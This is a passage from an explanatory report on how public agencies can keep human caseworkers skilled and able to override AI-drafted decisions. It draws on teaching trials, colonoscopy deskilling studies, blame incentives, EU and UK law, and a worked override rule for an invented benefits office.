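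Stephanie and Hannah welcomed the structure, but they came to focus on getting through the material. Stephanie called her routine "almost a little brainless for me". When some pupils struggled and others got bored, she set time limits and cut the number of new words, but she didn't change how she taught them. Hannah once spent ten minutes collecting her pupils' ideas about families to prepare them for a story, but didn't mention those ideas when the class read it the next day.

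Charles and Dorothy started from what each child could read. They found that the standard textbook didn't suit many of their pupils, so they gathered other books. Charles met the other third-grade reading teachers every Friday to compare methods, and his principal's comments helped him see that he was trying to teach too much at once. By the third year, Charles and Dorothy had become better at working out what each pupil needed. Stephanie said she had improved mainly in her pacing. She had begun to suspect that she was no longer teaching reading well, but she had neither the freedom nor the knowledge to do much about it.

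Valencia and colleagues conclude that the two teachers with weaker knowledge or more restrictive materials learned the least and were least able to adapt their teaching. Four cases can show in detail how a programme might stop a beginner from learning, but the teachers differed in too many other ways to establish that it did. Stephanie and Hannah also had fewer books, and both had trained under teachers who made them follow a set programme. Charles had been one of the strongest students on the course and wanted a school where teachers made decisions, so he may never have considered a job like Stephanie's. The researchers judged the teaching from observations and interviews, not from pupils' test scores.

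The cases also don't support leaving every beginner without guidance. Hannah had no guide for group discussions of novels. When she tried them, her pupils drifted off task, and later attempts went worse. The researchers doubted that she or Stephanie could have built a good programme unaided. Hannah also learned from her textbook. She came to think it had improved, although it was the same book. By the third year, she was choosing among its lessons more deliberately and had started using their structure to plan her Bible lessons.

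Neither woman had much help in understanding her materials. Stephanie learned her programme by watching a colleague, and she discovered that she hadn't been using parts of it as intended only when she had to train newcomers in her second year. The researchers recommend guides that explain the reasons for their suggestions, which an AI system can easily do. In the benefits office, the prompt "Ask whether the deposit was a loan, because loans don't count as income" teaches a new caseworker a rule that she can use when the system is off, whereas "Ask about the deposit" teaches her only a step.

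### Following a programme first and adapting it later

Quinn and Kim (2017), in *Scaffolding fidelity and adaptation in educational program implementation*, tested in a randomised trial whether teachers should have more freedom once they know a programme. Some teachers delivered a reading programme as written, while others adapted it within limits set by its designers. Teachers new to the programme learned more, and changed their teaching more, when they delivered it as written. Adapting it worked better for teachers who had already taught it. Pupils also gained more from the adaptive version, but only if their teacher had previously taught the programme as written.

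Experience with the programme itself mattered rather than years in the job, so even a caseworker with 20 years' service may need full guidance for a while when the office changes its procedure.

*Effectiveness of Structured Teacher Adaptations to an Evidence-Based Summer Literacy Program*, by Kim, Burkhauser and colleagues, describes what teachers changed in one such trial. Quinn and Kim also worked on this paper, and it may report the same experiment as their other one, so it would be unwise to count the two as separate confirmations. In the programme, READS, teachers give six scripted lessons on a routine for understanding books, and pupils then receive books by post over the summer. The trial took place in 27 high-poverty schools in North Carolina that had used the standard version the year before. The researchers randomly chose 13 of them to adapt it, and 125 fourth-grade teachers took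 part across the two groups.

The adapting teachers could change the content and timing of a lesson, but they couldn't drop any of the programme's main parts, and pupils still had to learn to use the routine by themselves. The researchers explained the evidence behind each part, gave every school its results from the previous year, and asked each team of teachers for a plan. Nine schools changed the timing of the lessons, for example by teaching them once or twice a week instead of on consecutive days. In one arrangement, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking families had separate rooms at the family event. Teachers also overrode the computer's recommended book level for 109 pupils, moving them to an easier or harder one.

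In the autumn, pupils in the adapting schools scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in reading comprehension than pupils in the other schools. The difference is small, but earlier experiments found an average effect of only 0.06 for the programme as a whole. Teachers in both groups kept closely to the core of the lessons. However, the adapting teachers had more meetings with the researchers and took on more work, so the freedom to adapt may not explain the whole difference.

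Kim and colleagues also discuss two older studies. In Lemons and colleagues (2014), teachers who already knew a peer-tutoring programme could change activities labelled "noncore" but not the core ones. Their pupils did better by 0.25 to 0.60 standard deviations than pupils whose teachers taught the programme as written. The teachers weren't randomly assigned, so those who adapted it may have been better teachers already. Blakely and colleagues (1987) looked at seven education and criminal justice programmes and found better results where staff had added to the programme, but not where they had modified existing parts. RTI's observers also judged teachers' additions more favourably than their other changes.

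*Asset-Based Implementation of Structured Adaptations in an Online Third-Grade Content Literacy Intervention* (Relyea, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial with 95 teachers and 1,914 pupils in 26 schools, taught live over Zoom while schools were closed during the pandemic. One group of teachers taught the programme exactly as designed. The other could adjust the pace, give pupils more support and change how they worked together. Before planning any changes, these teachers took tests on the programme's ideas, first alone and then in teams. Their pupils scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in science reading and 0.09 higher in science knowledge than the other group's pupils. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 53 or 54 per cent of it. Every pupil in the trial received the programme, so the result compares two ways of using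 it and doesn't measure the effect of the programme itself. The teachers who were free to adapt it had again received extra training as well.

Many teachers would rather follow a script than adapt a lesson. Zucker, Mesa and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Implementation Outcomes for Scripted and Adaptive Versions of the Developing Talkers*, randomly assigned 54 teachers of young children to a scripted or an adaptive version of a read-aloud curriculum. In interviews at the end, nearly 88 per cent preferred the scripted version, because adapting took time to plan. The two groups kept to the curriculum equally closely. Teachers who started with more knowledge and skill carried it out better, which fits the experience of Charles and Dorothy. The comparison did not cover what children learned.

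An agency that offers its workers discretion but no time to plan should expect most of them to stick to the script. One compromise is what Neuman's *Beyond Scripts* calls a "soft script", which fixes the objectives, key words and suggested questions but lets the teacher change the wording and pace. Using one would take a busy worker less effort than planning changes from scratch.

The randomised trials found gains from structured adaptation that are too small to be an agency's only reason for adopting it. For front-line oversight, it would be enough if adaptation did no harm, because workers who adapt a procedure have to understand what each part is for, and that understanding should also help them notice when a part is wrong. None of these trials tested whether it helps them do so.

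### Polish doctors who used AI on some days and not on others

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen, and across 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

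*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

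Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without the tool, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. Troya and colleagues had earlier found that doctors' eyes travelled less while the AI was on, so a doctor who has grown used to waiting for a marker may search less when there isn't one.

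The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never received the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists the season, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

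The doctors may also have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more rushed. The study counted 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI, though these counts may not reflect the centres' real workload.

It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Those numbers are too small to rule out harm. A clinic could even find more adenomas overall despite some deskilling. If AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on, and deskilling lowers it by 6 when AI is off, the clinic would find more as long as it used AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. That threshold would be higher if the randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI, as they might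 if doctors who took part in both groups were already searching less carefully on days without it.

### Whether the loss lasts

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

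| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the doctors with the lowest starting rates did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination, so there was no sign that the AI had taught them. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly in any phase. A lasting drop as large as the one in the Polish study would be hard to reconcile with these results, although the two studies counted different growths.

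The findings are compatible because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once exposure ends. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but not one where AI is in daily use and occasionally fails.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The phases also spanned about two years, when doctors at that stage might be expected to improve anyway. AI could have slowed their learning without lowering their rate, and the trial can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI.

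Other studies are mostly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after it was introduced. Doctors who were already good at detection improved faster, while weaker ones showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but over three years it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary experience. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had used AI in their early training later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

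Experts who commented on the Polish study called for regular practice without AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Such practice is sensible but may not be enough. After the tool was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half of their eligible examinations without it, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the drop, doctors need more than unaided practice to keep their skill. The most likely missing element is feedback, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually has no way of knowing it that day.

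None of these studies involved caseworkers. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a quick visual skill, while judging a claim depends on knowing the rules and asking questions. The two skills could fade at different rates, so an agency needs to measure skill loss among its own workers.

### What practice costs and when it pays off

Practice is easy to cut because it takes time now and prevents errors later. Suppose AI drafts decisions on all 360 claims that need a caseworker at the benefits office each week, and 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong. A caseworker takes 12 minutes to check a draft and 30 minutes to decide a claim without one. Setting aside one claim in ten for unaided work would take an extra 10.8 hours a week.

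Suppose that without practice, the share of errors caseworkers catch would fall from 80 per cent by one percentage point a month. With 18 wrong drafts a week, each lost point lets through another 0.18 errors a week. Each error takes ten hours to put right, so that adds 1.8 hours of work a week. After six months without practice, the extra errors would create 10.8 hours of work a week, as much as the practice takes. The total time saved would exceed the total time spent on practice only after a year.

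A manager who has to show results within six months would therefore cut the practice and appear to have saved time, especially since much of the harm occurs outside the office.

The calculation assumes that skill fades steadily and that practising on one claim in ten is enough to preserve it. The Polish results cast doubt on the second assumption. The answer also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If only 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, the benefits of practice would take five years to make up for its drawbacks, and preserving skill might not be reason enough to have it.

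An office can lose a skill through staff turnover even if no individual forgets anything. If two of an office's ten experienced caseworkers leave each year and their replacements only ever approve the AI's drafts, within five years nobody there will have decided a claim alone. The office would then have nobody to teach the skill, and could only check whether the AI's decisions were still sound by asking the AI or an outsider.

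### A schedule for withdrawing guidance

The office can give new caseworkers full guidance and withdraw it as they show they can work without it. The teaching trials support this order, but nobody has tested this particular schedule.

| Stage | Help from the system | What the caseworker does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the procedure | Full script and drafted decisions, with the reason for each step | Follows the steps and explains them to a supervisor | She can explain the steps in an ordinary claim |
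| Deciding alone | The system's answer and reasons, but only after she has decided | Decides, then settles any disagreement with a supervisor | She gets at least 18 of 20 old claims right without help |
| Adapting | A list of required points, and advice when she asks | Changes the order and wording, and adds her own questions | Her changes improve more decisions than they spoil |
| Keeping the skill | Whatever help suits the claim | Decides one claim in ten without help | She repeats an earlier stage if her unaided results get worse |

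The second-stage test should use claims whose right answers a reviewer has already established. With only twenty claims, a caseworker who is right 70 per cent of the time would pass by luck about once in 28 attempts, but one who is right 90 per cent of the time would fail about a third of the time, so the office should allow a second attempt with different claims. It should also pass people for particular kinds of claim, since someone may be ready to judge wages long before self-employment.

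Moving people on after a fixed number of months would be simpler, but it would hold back someone like Charles and might take help away from someone like Hannah too early. But a short-staffed supervisor has a reason to keep caseworkers at the first stage, where they get through the most claims, so the office should record how long each person has spent at each stage.

Beginners also need some easy claims, but the office now automatically grants the 240 routine claims that new caseworkers used to learn on. The weekly check of 12 random grants can partly replace that practice. A newcomer can decide each of the 12 from the original file before seeing what the system did, and an experienced colleague can then complete the check.

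The claims that experienced caseworkers decide without the system's help should be chosen at random, because caseworkers who choose their own will tend to pick easy ones. The system can still review these decisions before the letters go out, so that mistakes made in practice don't harm claimants. The review also shows the caseworker right away if she forgot a rule, but not if a fact never reached the file.

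To learn to judge well, a caseworker needs to find out what happened after her decisions, which the Allegheny screeners rarely did. The benefits office could send each caseworker a monthly list of her decisions that were changed on appeal or review, with the fact that made the difference. The list should include errors in drafts she approved. Telling her after every approval that all was well would probably make her less vigilant, as constant feedback did in the experiments on rare targets.

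### When to let a skill go

Agencies don't need to preserve every skill. Few people would want caseworkers to practise adding up a year's wages by hand. An agency can reasonably let workers lose a skill if the system is reliably better at the task, nobody needs the skill to notice the system's mistakes, and the work can wait or be done elsewhere when the system fails.

Adding up declared income meets all three conditions. Judging an unusual deposit doesn't, because the caseworker's sense of what looks odd prompts her to pick up the phone. Some skills also support others, so a caseworker who never reads bank statements may lose that sense even if the software reads them perfectly. The office should ask its best caseworkers what they learn from a task before automating it.

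Agencies may also be able to avoid the risk of deskilling by giving AI help only to workers who benefit from it. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised detection among less experienced doctors but not among experienced ones, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest giving it mainly to doctors early in their careers. An agency that finds the same pattern has little reason to risk deskilling its experts. It would still need to withdraw the help from beginners at some point, since there was no sign in the trial that less experienced doctors had learned anything lasting from using AI.

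If the office lets its workers lose a skill, it needs a fallback for when the system is down or its output can't be trusted. For work that can wait a few days, a queue may be enough, provided the office can make emergency payments to people who have no money. For urgent work, the office needs a few people who still do the task regularly, or an agreement with another office that has such people. Written instructions alone are a poor fallback if nobody has followed them for years. The office should occasionally switch the system off for a day to test whether the fallback works.

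A plan for working without the AI also needs enough staff. Without AI, the office's 600 weekly claims take 300 hours, which is exactly what ten caseworkers have. If the office had kept only the four caseworkers it needed to check drafts, they could decide 240 claims a week, even if they had kept all their skills. The queue would grow by 360 claimants every week until the system came back.

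## Giving workers the authority to disagree with the system

Even when office policy permits overrides, a caseworker with the time and skill to spot a wrong draft may still approve it. Correcting it can mean extra paperwork, a worse score on her manager's report and blame if she turns out to be mistaken. If she approves it and the claimant wins on appeal, she can say she followed the system.

### Why workers follow advice they doubt

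In the invented benefits office, suppose a caseworker can approve a draft refusal with one click but has to fill in a 20-minute form to override it. A wrongful refusal takes ten hours to put right, so filling in the form saves time overall if the draft has more than about a 3 per cent chance of being wrong. But the caseworker spends the 20 minutes, while the claimant and the appeals staff spend most of the ten hours. The office can fix this by making both choices take about the same effort. For every draft refusal, she would record the fact that decided the case, whether or not she agreed with the draft, and the software would rewrite the letter if she changed the outcome.

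Some agencies also require a supervisor's approval for an override but not for agreement, as Allegheny County did when screeners wanted to close a report with a very high score. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists this among the safeguards that agencies already use and researchers still need to evaluate. The requirement can stop bad overrides, which matters because most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, but it can also stop good overrides. A better design ties approval to the harm a wrong decision could do. A caseworker could approve a small grant on her own, while a large debt would need a second person's approval even if she and the system agreed.

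Managers may also track how often each worker agrees with the system, because the figure is easy to collect. Suppose the office expects 98 per cent agreement and 5 per cent of the system's drafts are wrong. A caseworker who catches 80 per cent of the errors and never changes a correct draft will agree with 96 per cent of the drafts, so she will miss the target because she corrected errors.

Green found official guidance warning that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions should count as fully automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but a minimum override rate would push workers to change good drafts, and to change more of them as the system improved. The office should leave how often workers agree with the system out of their appraisals and have a reviewer check samples of both approvals and overrides.

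Workers who know that a system is assessing them may also change the information it receives. *Discretion in Fidelity Practice* (Maschke, 2026), a conference paper, reports preliminary results from a study of a child welfare non-profit in a small rural American state. A 2018 federal law, the Family First Prevention Services Act, ties federal money to proof that workers deliver approved services as designed, but lets organisations choose how to check. The non-profit used an AI tool that records workers' sessions with clients and reports how closely the workers follow motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Maschke interviewed 25 front-line workers and 15 leaders, and observed for more than 120 hours.

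Some workers thought the tool could improve their skills, but most found it psychologically unsafe for themselves and their clients, and regarded it as one more formality. They could still decide which sessions to record. Some chose talkative clients, who would give the tool plenty to assess, while others chose sessions with little personal content, to protect clients' privacy and trust. Others recorded whoever they were seeing when a deadline approached. Managers didn't know what data the government would eventually want, which gave them reason to collect as much as possible. The resulting reports covered sessions that might not represent the work at all. The tool assessed workers instead of advising them, so the study is only indirect evidence about overrides. But caseworkers with an agreement target might find similar ways around it, such as passing doubtful claims to a colleague.

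Blame is the hardest incentive to change. Let q be the probability that a draft refusal is wrong, F the blame a caseworker expects for following a wrong draft, and D the blame for departing from a correct one. If she cared only about blame, she would override when

q × F > (1 − q) × D, which is the same as q > D ÷ (D + F).

Suppose a worker gets four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the system's draft decision as for wrongly following it. To minimise blame, she will override it only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. Now suppose the draft is a refusal, and a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful grant. To minimise harm, she should override it whenever she is more than 20 per cent sure that it is wrong. When she is between 20 and 80 per cent sure, fear of blame leads her to approve refusals that the office should want her to overturn.

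Real caseworkers care about more than blame, and many would phone the claimant to be more certain. But the office can also bring F and D closer together. It should review a wrong approval the same way as a wrong override, and judge both by what the caseworker knew and had time to find out.

### Whether workers still feel answerable

A worker can feel answerable for a decision without fearing punishment if she expects to have to explain it to somebody who has the right to ask and knows enough to judge her answer. Xiao and colleagues, in *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (Government Information Quarterly, 2026), tested whether AI help weakens this feeling. In their vignette experiment, 399 respondents read a description of a situation and answered questions about it. The researchers varied two features of the situation, with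 two versions of each (a 2 × 2 design).

AI help reduced officials' sense of accountability, especially their expectation of having to explain a decision. An important reason was that they felt they had less discretion. The researchers also looked at gender representation, the idea that officials may serve people of their own gender better. To their surprise, it made the drop in accountability larger.

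If the finding holds in real offices, a caseworker who thinks the system has already decided may read the file less carefully because she doesn't expect anyone to ask her about it. The experiment can't establish that, since it measured reactions to a described situation, not how many errors people caught. But it does suggest that authority to override the system could help even when the worker never uses it, by reminding her that the decision is hers.

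The study also points to a problem with removing blame entirely. If the office promised never to hold caseworkers responsible for anything, they would no longer fear overriding the system, but they might also stop expecting to explain themselves. It would be better for a supervisor to regularly ask each caseworker to explain a few recent decisions, including some where she agreed with the system, and to discipline only carelessness and dishonesty.

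### Who takes the blame when a system fails

Even a careful worker may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such workers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the designers had not provided a direct reading, and the plant's managers had known for weeks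 about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

Operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to override an automatic safety system, and they made the accident worse when they did. The authority to override is dangerous without good information, which is another reason to give caseworkers the original file along with the power to reject a draft.

Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him incorrectly. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief called the case "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the commanding officer and the detective, who had not chosen to buy the system. But according to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

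The public may also expect the worker to answer for the system. In an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, 2025), citizens thought it more legitimate for the officials who operate an AI system to answer for it than for its developers to do so. That is not quite the same as blaming the officials, but it could help an agency deflect criticism.

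The best reply to Elish is that agencies can prevent this. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost, and argue that such arrangements result from design decisions, not from AI itself. They want agencies to keep clear lines of human accountability and ensure that workers can verify that a system is working correctly. They would also keep AI out of uses that would weaken an agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. Their argument is theoretical, and an agency's leaders may prefer unclear lines of responsibility, but a buyer can insist on clear ones before signing a contract.

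Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office approves a draft refusal that ignores the letter on page 31 about the sister's loan. If she had 12 minutes to review the draft and didn't open the file, she is responsible. If her manager gave her only two minutes, the manager is responsible. If the software failed to display page 31, the people who designed, tested and bought it are responsible. The office could write down this division of responsibility before launch and name both the caseworker and the manager in charge of the system on every decision letter.

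### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Green goes further than Elish and argues that a rule requiring human oversight can itself do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and papers about particular risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

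He argues first that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They often follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem. He then argues that a promise of oversight reassures the public anyway, so agencies can adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing jobseekers. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

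Green finds a similar contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score may change sentences, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

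One proposal, called institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and show by experiment that workers can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The people who choose the system would therefore need to justify it with more than a promise that staff will check the output.

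There are good replies to the first step. Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments or courts, where people rarely had facts that the algorithm lacked. He acknowledges the Allegheny screeners as an exception. His evidence is a strong reason to doubt caseworkers' judgment in offices where they only read the file, but a weaker reason where they investigate.

Even with institutional oversight, workers still need the power to object. Tests before launch may miss a fault that appears only in daily use, like the wrong inputs in Allegheny. Until the fault is repaired, somebody has to protect the families or claimants whose cases come up. Green's own plan includes monitoring after launch, so the two forms of oversight are compatible.

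His second step is harder to answer. An agency can cite each override as proof that its safeguards work while the faulty rule stays in place for everyone else. An agency that wouldn't run a system without a caseworker checking it ought to know how many of the system's errors she catches.

### What the law requires of someone who confirms drafts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

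These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system on the market before the deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring these older systems into line, so an agency shouldn't treat the exemption as permanent.

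Article 14 concentrates on what the developer must build, although a caseworker's workload and her manager's attitude may matter more. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 does require the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amended Act also requires agencies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

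Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Official guidance quoted by Green says that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", so a caseworker's signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22.

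The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. A lender had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A claimant whose caseworker nearly always follows the system's drafts could therefore argue that producing the draft was itself an automated decision. The ruling concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so a court might reason differently about a draft that never leaves the agency.

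The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

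A decision that fails the British test is often still lawful. An agency may make most important decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as many benefits decisions do.

| Rule | What a court or regulator would examine | What the caseworker needs |
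|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether a person can understand, question and reverse the output | Training, information about the system's known weaknesses, and a working way to reject a draft |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether she really decides or the draft settles the result | Power to change the outcome, and evidence besides the draft to weigh |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether a person had a meaningful part in taking the decision | Time to consider the claim before the letter goes out, since a later review comes after the decision |

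None of these rules sets a minimum time per draft, an acceptable rate of agreement or a share of errors that the caseworker must catch. The office has to set those standards itself and keep records showing that it meets them.

### Accountable discretion and its limits

Giving caseworkers more authority normally makes their decisions harder to supervise, because auditors rely on uniform procedures and discretion makes decisions less uniform. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that AI can ease this trade-off through accountable discretion, a proposal to give workers more room to decide while comparing the decisions they make. A worker who questions a generative AI system, refines its answers and then decides can leave a record of her reasoning. Her supervisor can then review it instead of only checking whether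 she followed the procedure.

Goldsmith and Yang recommend five principles for accountable discretion: equal access to AI, flexible administrative structures, good data governance, decisions led by people, and oversight that involves citizens. In the benefits office, this would mean experienced caseworkers could decide more kinds of claim without permission, provided they recorded their reasons and somebody compared their decisions.

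Goldsmith and Yang's argument is mainly conceptual, and they acknowledge risks from biased data, opaque algorithms and responsibility split among too many people. They focus on the discretion that formal rules grant and set aside how much workers feel they have. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that this feeling matters, so an office could grant wide authority on paper and see little change.

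The record may also be less informative than a supervisor expects. The managers in Jorna and Wagenaar's Dutch study couldn't see the judgment behind recorded decisions, and the workers in Maschke's study chose which conversations the tool had access to. A caseworker could likewise decide during a phone call and ask the AI for a respectable reason afterwards. Supervisors therefore need to speak to some of the claimants as well as read the records.

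### An override rule for the benefits office

The caseworker responsible for a claim may override any draft. If the change favours the claimant and the office can reverse it later, it takes effect at once. A second caseworker must agree before she refuses a claim the draft would grant or adds a debt. New caseworkers take their disagreements with a draft to a supervisor until they pass the test for deciding alone. The office doesn't limit the number of overrides, because a caseworker with a limit will let smaller errors stand. A caseworker who has doubts but not enough evidence can flag the draft and get a colleague's opinion before anything goes out.

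For each override, the worker chooses one of four reasons, adds a sentence and links to the evidence, which should take about two minutes. The reasons are separate because different people have to act on them.

| Reason | Example | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| The file lacked a fact | The claimant explained by phone that a deposit was a loan | Whoever designs the claim form |
| The draft missed a fact in the file | A letter on page 31 described the loan | The technical team or the vendor |
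| The draft misapplied a rule | It counted a loan as income | The technical team, with a lawyer |
| The rule led to an unreasonable result | A claim lapsed because the claimant was in hospital on the deadline | The policy manager, who can seek an exception or a new rule |

In the last case, the caseworker can change the outcome only as far as the law allows, but she should record the problem even if she has to apply the rule.

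One experienced caseworker reads all the reasons for overrides every week. If 5 per cent of the 360 drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch 80 per cent of those, she will have about 14 overrides to read. At ten minutes each, that takes less than two and a half hours, which the office has to schedule. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from one training course, who described staff so busy that extra oversight duties felt like a burden. Compliance units there mostly got involved at particular moments, such as the start of a project. The researchers recommend giving much of the oversight to the departments that use a system while keeping some of it central. The sample is small, but the advice suits a job that depends on knowing what an ordinary claim looks like.

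The reader can find patterns that her colleagues can't. Suppose a fault makes 1 per cent of the drafts wrong in the same way, or between three and four a week. Caseworkers correct about three of them, but ten people share the work, so each corrects one only about every three or four weeks. Each may think it's a one-off, and the office could keep compensating for the fault without identifying it, as the Allegheny screeners seem to have done.

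Three overrides with the same cause within a month should start an investigation, and one is enough if the harm is serious. The person reading the overrides can stop the system from drafting that kind of decision during the investigation. The team responsible has ten working days to find the cause, correct it, and search for earlier claims with the same fault, including those that caseworkers approved. It also tells the caseworkers who reported the problem what it changed, so they have a reason to report the next one. If the team misses the deadline, the report goes to an auditor outside the department, because staff gave accurate warnings about Robodebt inside their department and it didn't act on them.

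The office also needs to check whether overrides help some claimants more than others. Green recommends tracking them for racial disparities, but override rates alone don't explain why a disparity exists. Suppose that in a year the system drafts 2,000 refusals for each of two ethnic groups, and caseworkers overturn 120 in the first group and 60 in the second. The caseworkers may be favouring the first group, or the system may have wrongly refused more of its claims.

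To find out, a reviewer investigates a random sample of 400 refusals that caseworkers let stand in each group. Eight are wrong in the first group and 20 in the second. At those rates, all the refusals left standing would include about 38 errors in the first group and 97 in the second. If every override was right, the drafts contained almost the same number of errors for both groups, 158 and 157. But caseworkers corrected 76 per cent of them for the first group and only 38 per cent for the second. At half an hour each, the 800 reviews would take about eight hours a week over the year.

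The reasons and the phone records may explain the difference. Caseworkers might be phoning the first group more often, or claimants in the second group might find it harder to explain themselves in English. Either way, the office should help the second group, for example by requiring a phone call before every refusal and providing an interpreter. Restricting overrides instead would bring the rates closer together, but only by wrongly refusing more people in the first group.

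## Testing whether workers still catch errors

The benefits office now has an override rule and someone who reads the reasons every week, but overrides show only the errors that caseworkers noticed. To find out how many errors they missed, the office also has to check drafts they approved and give them some drafts it knows are wrong.

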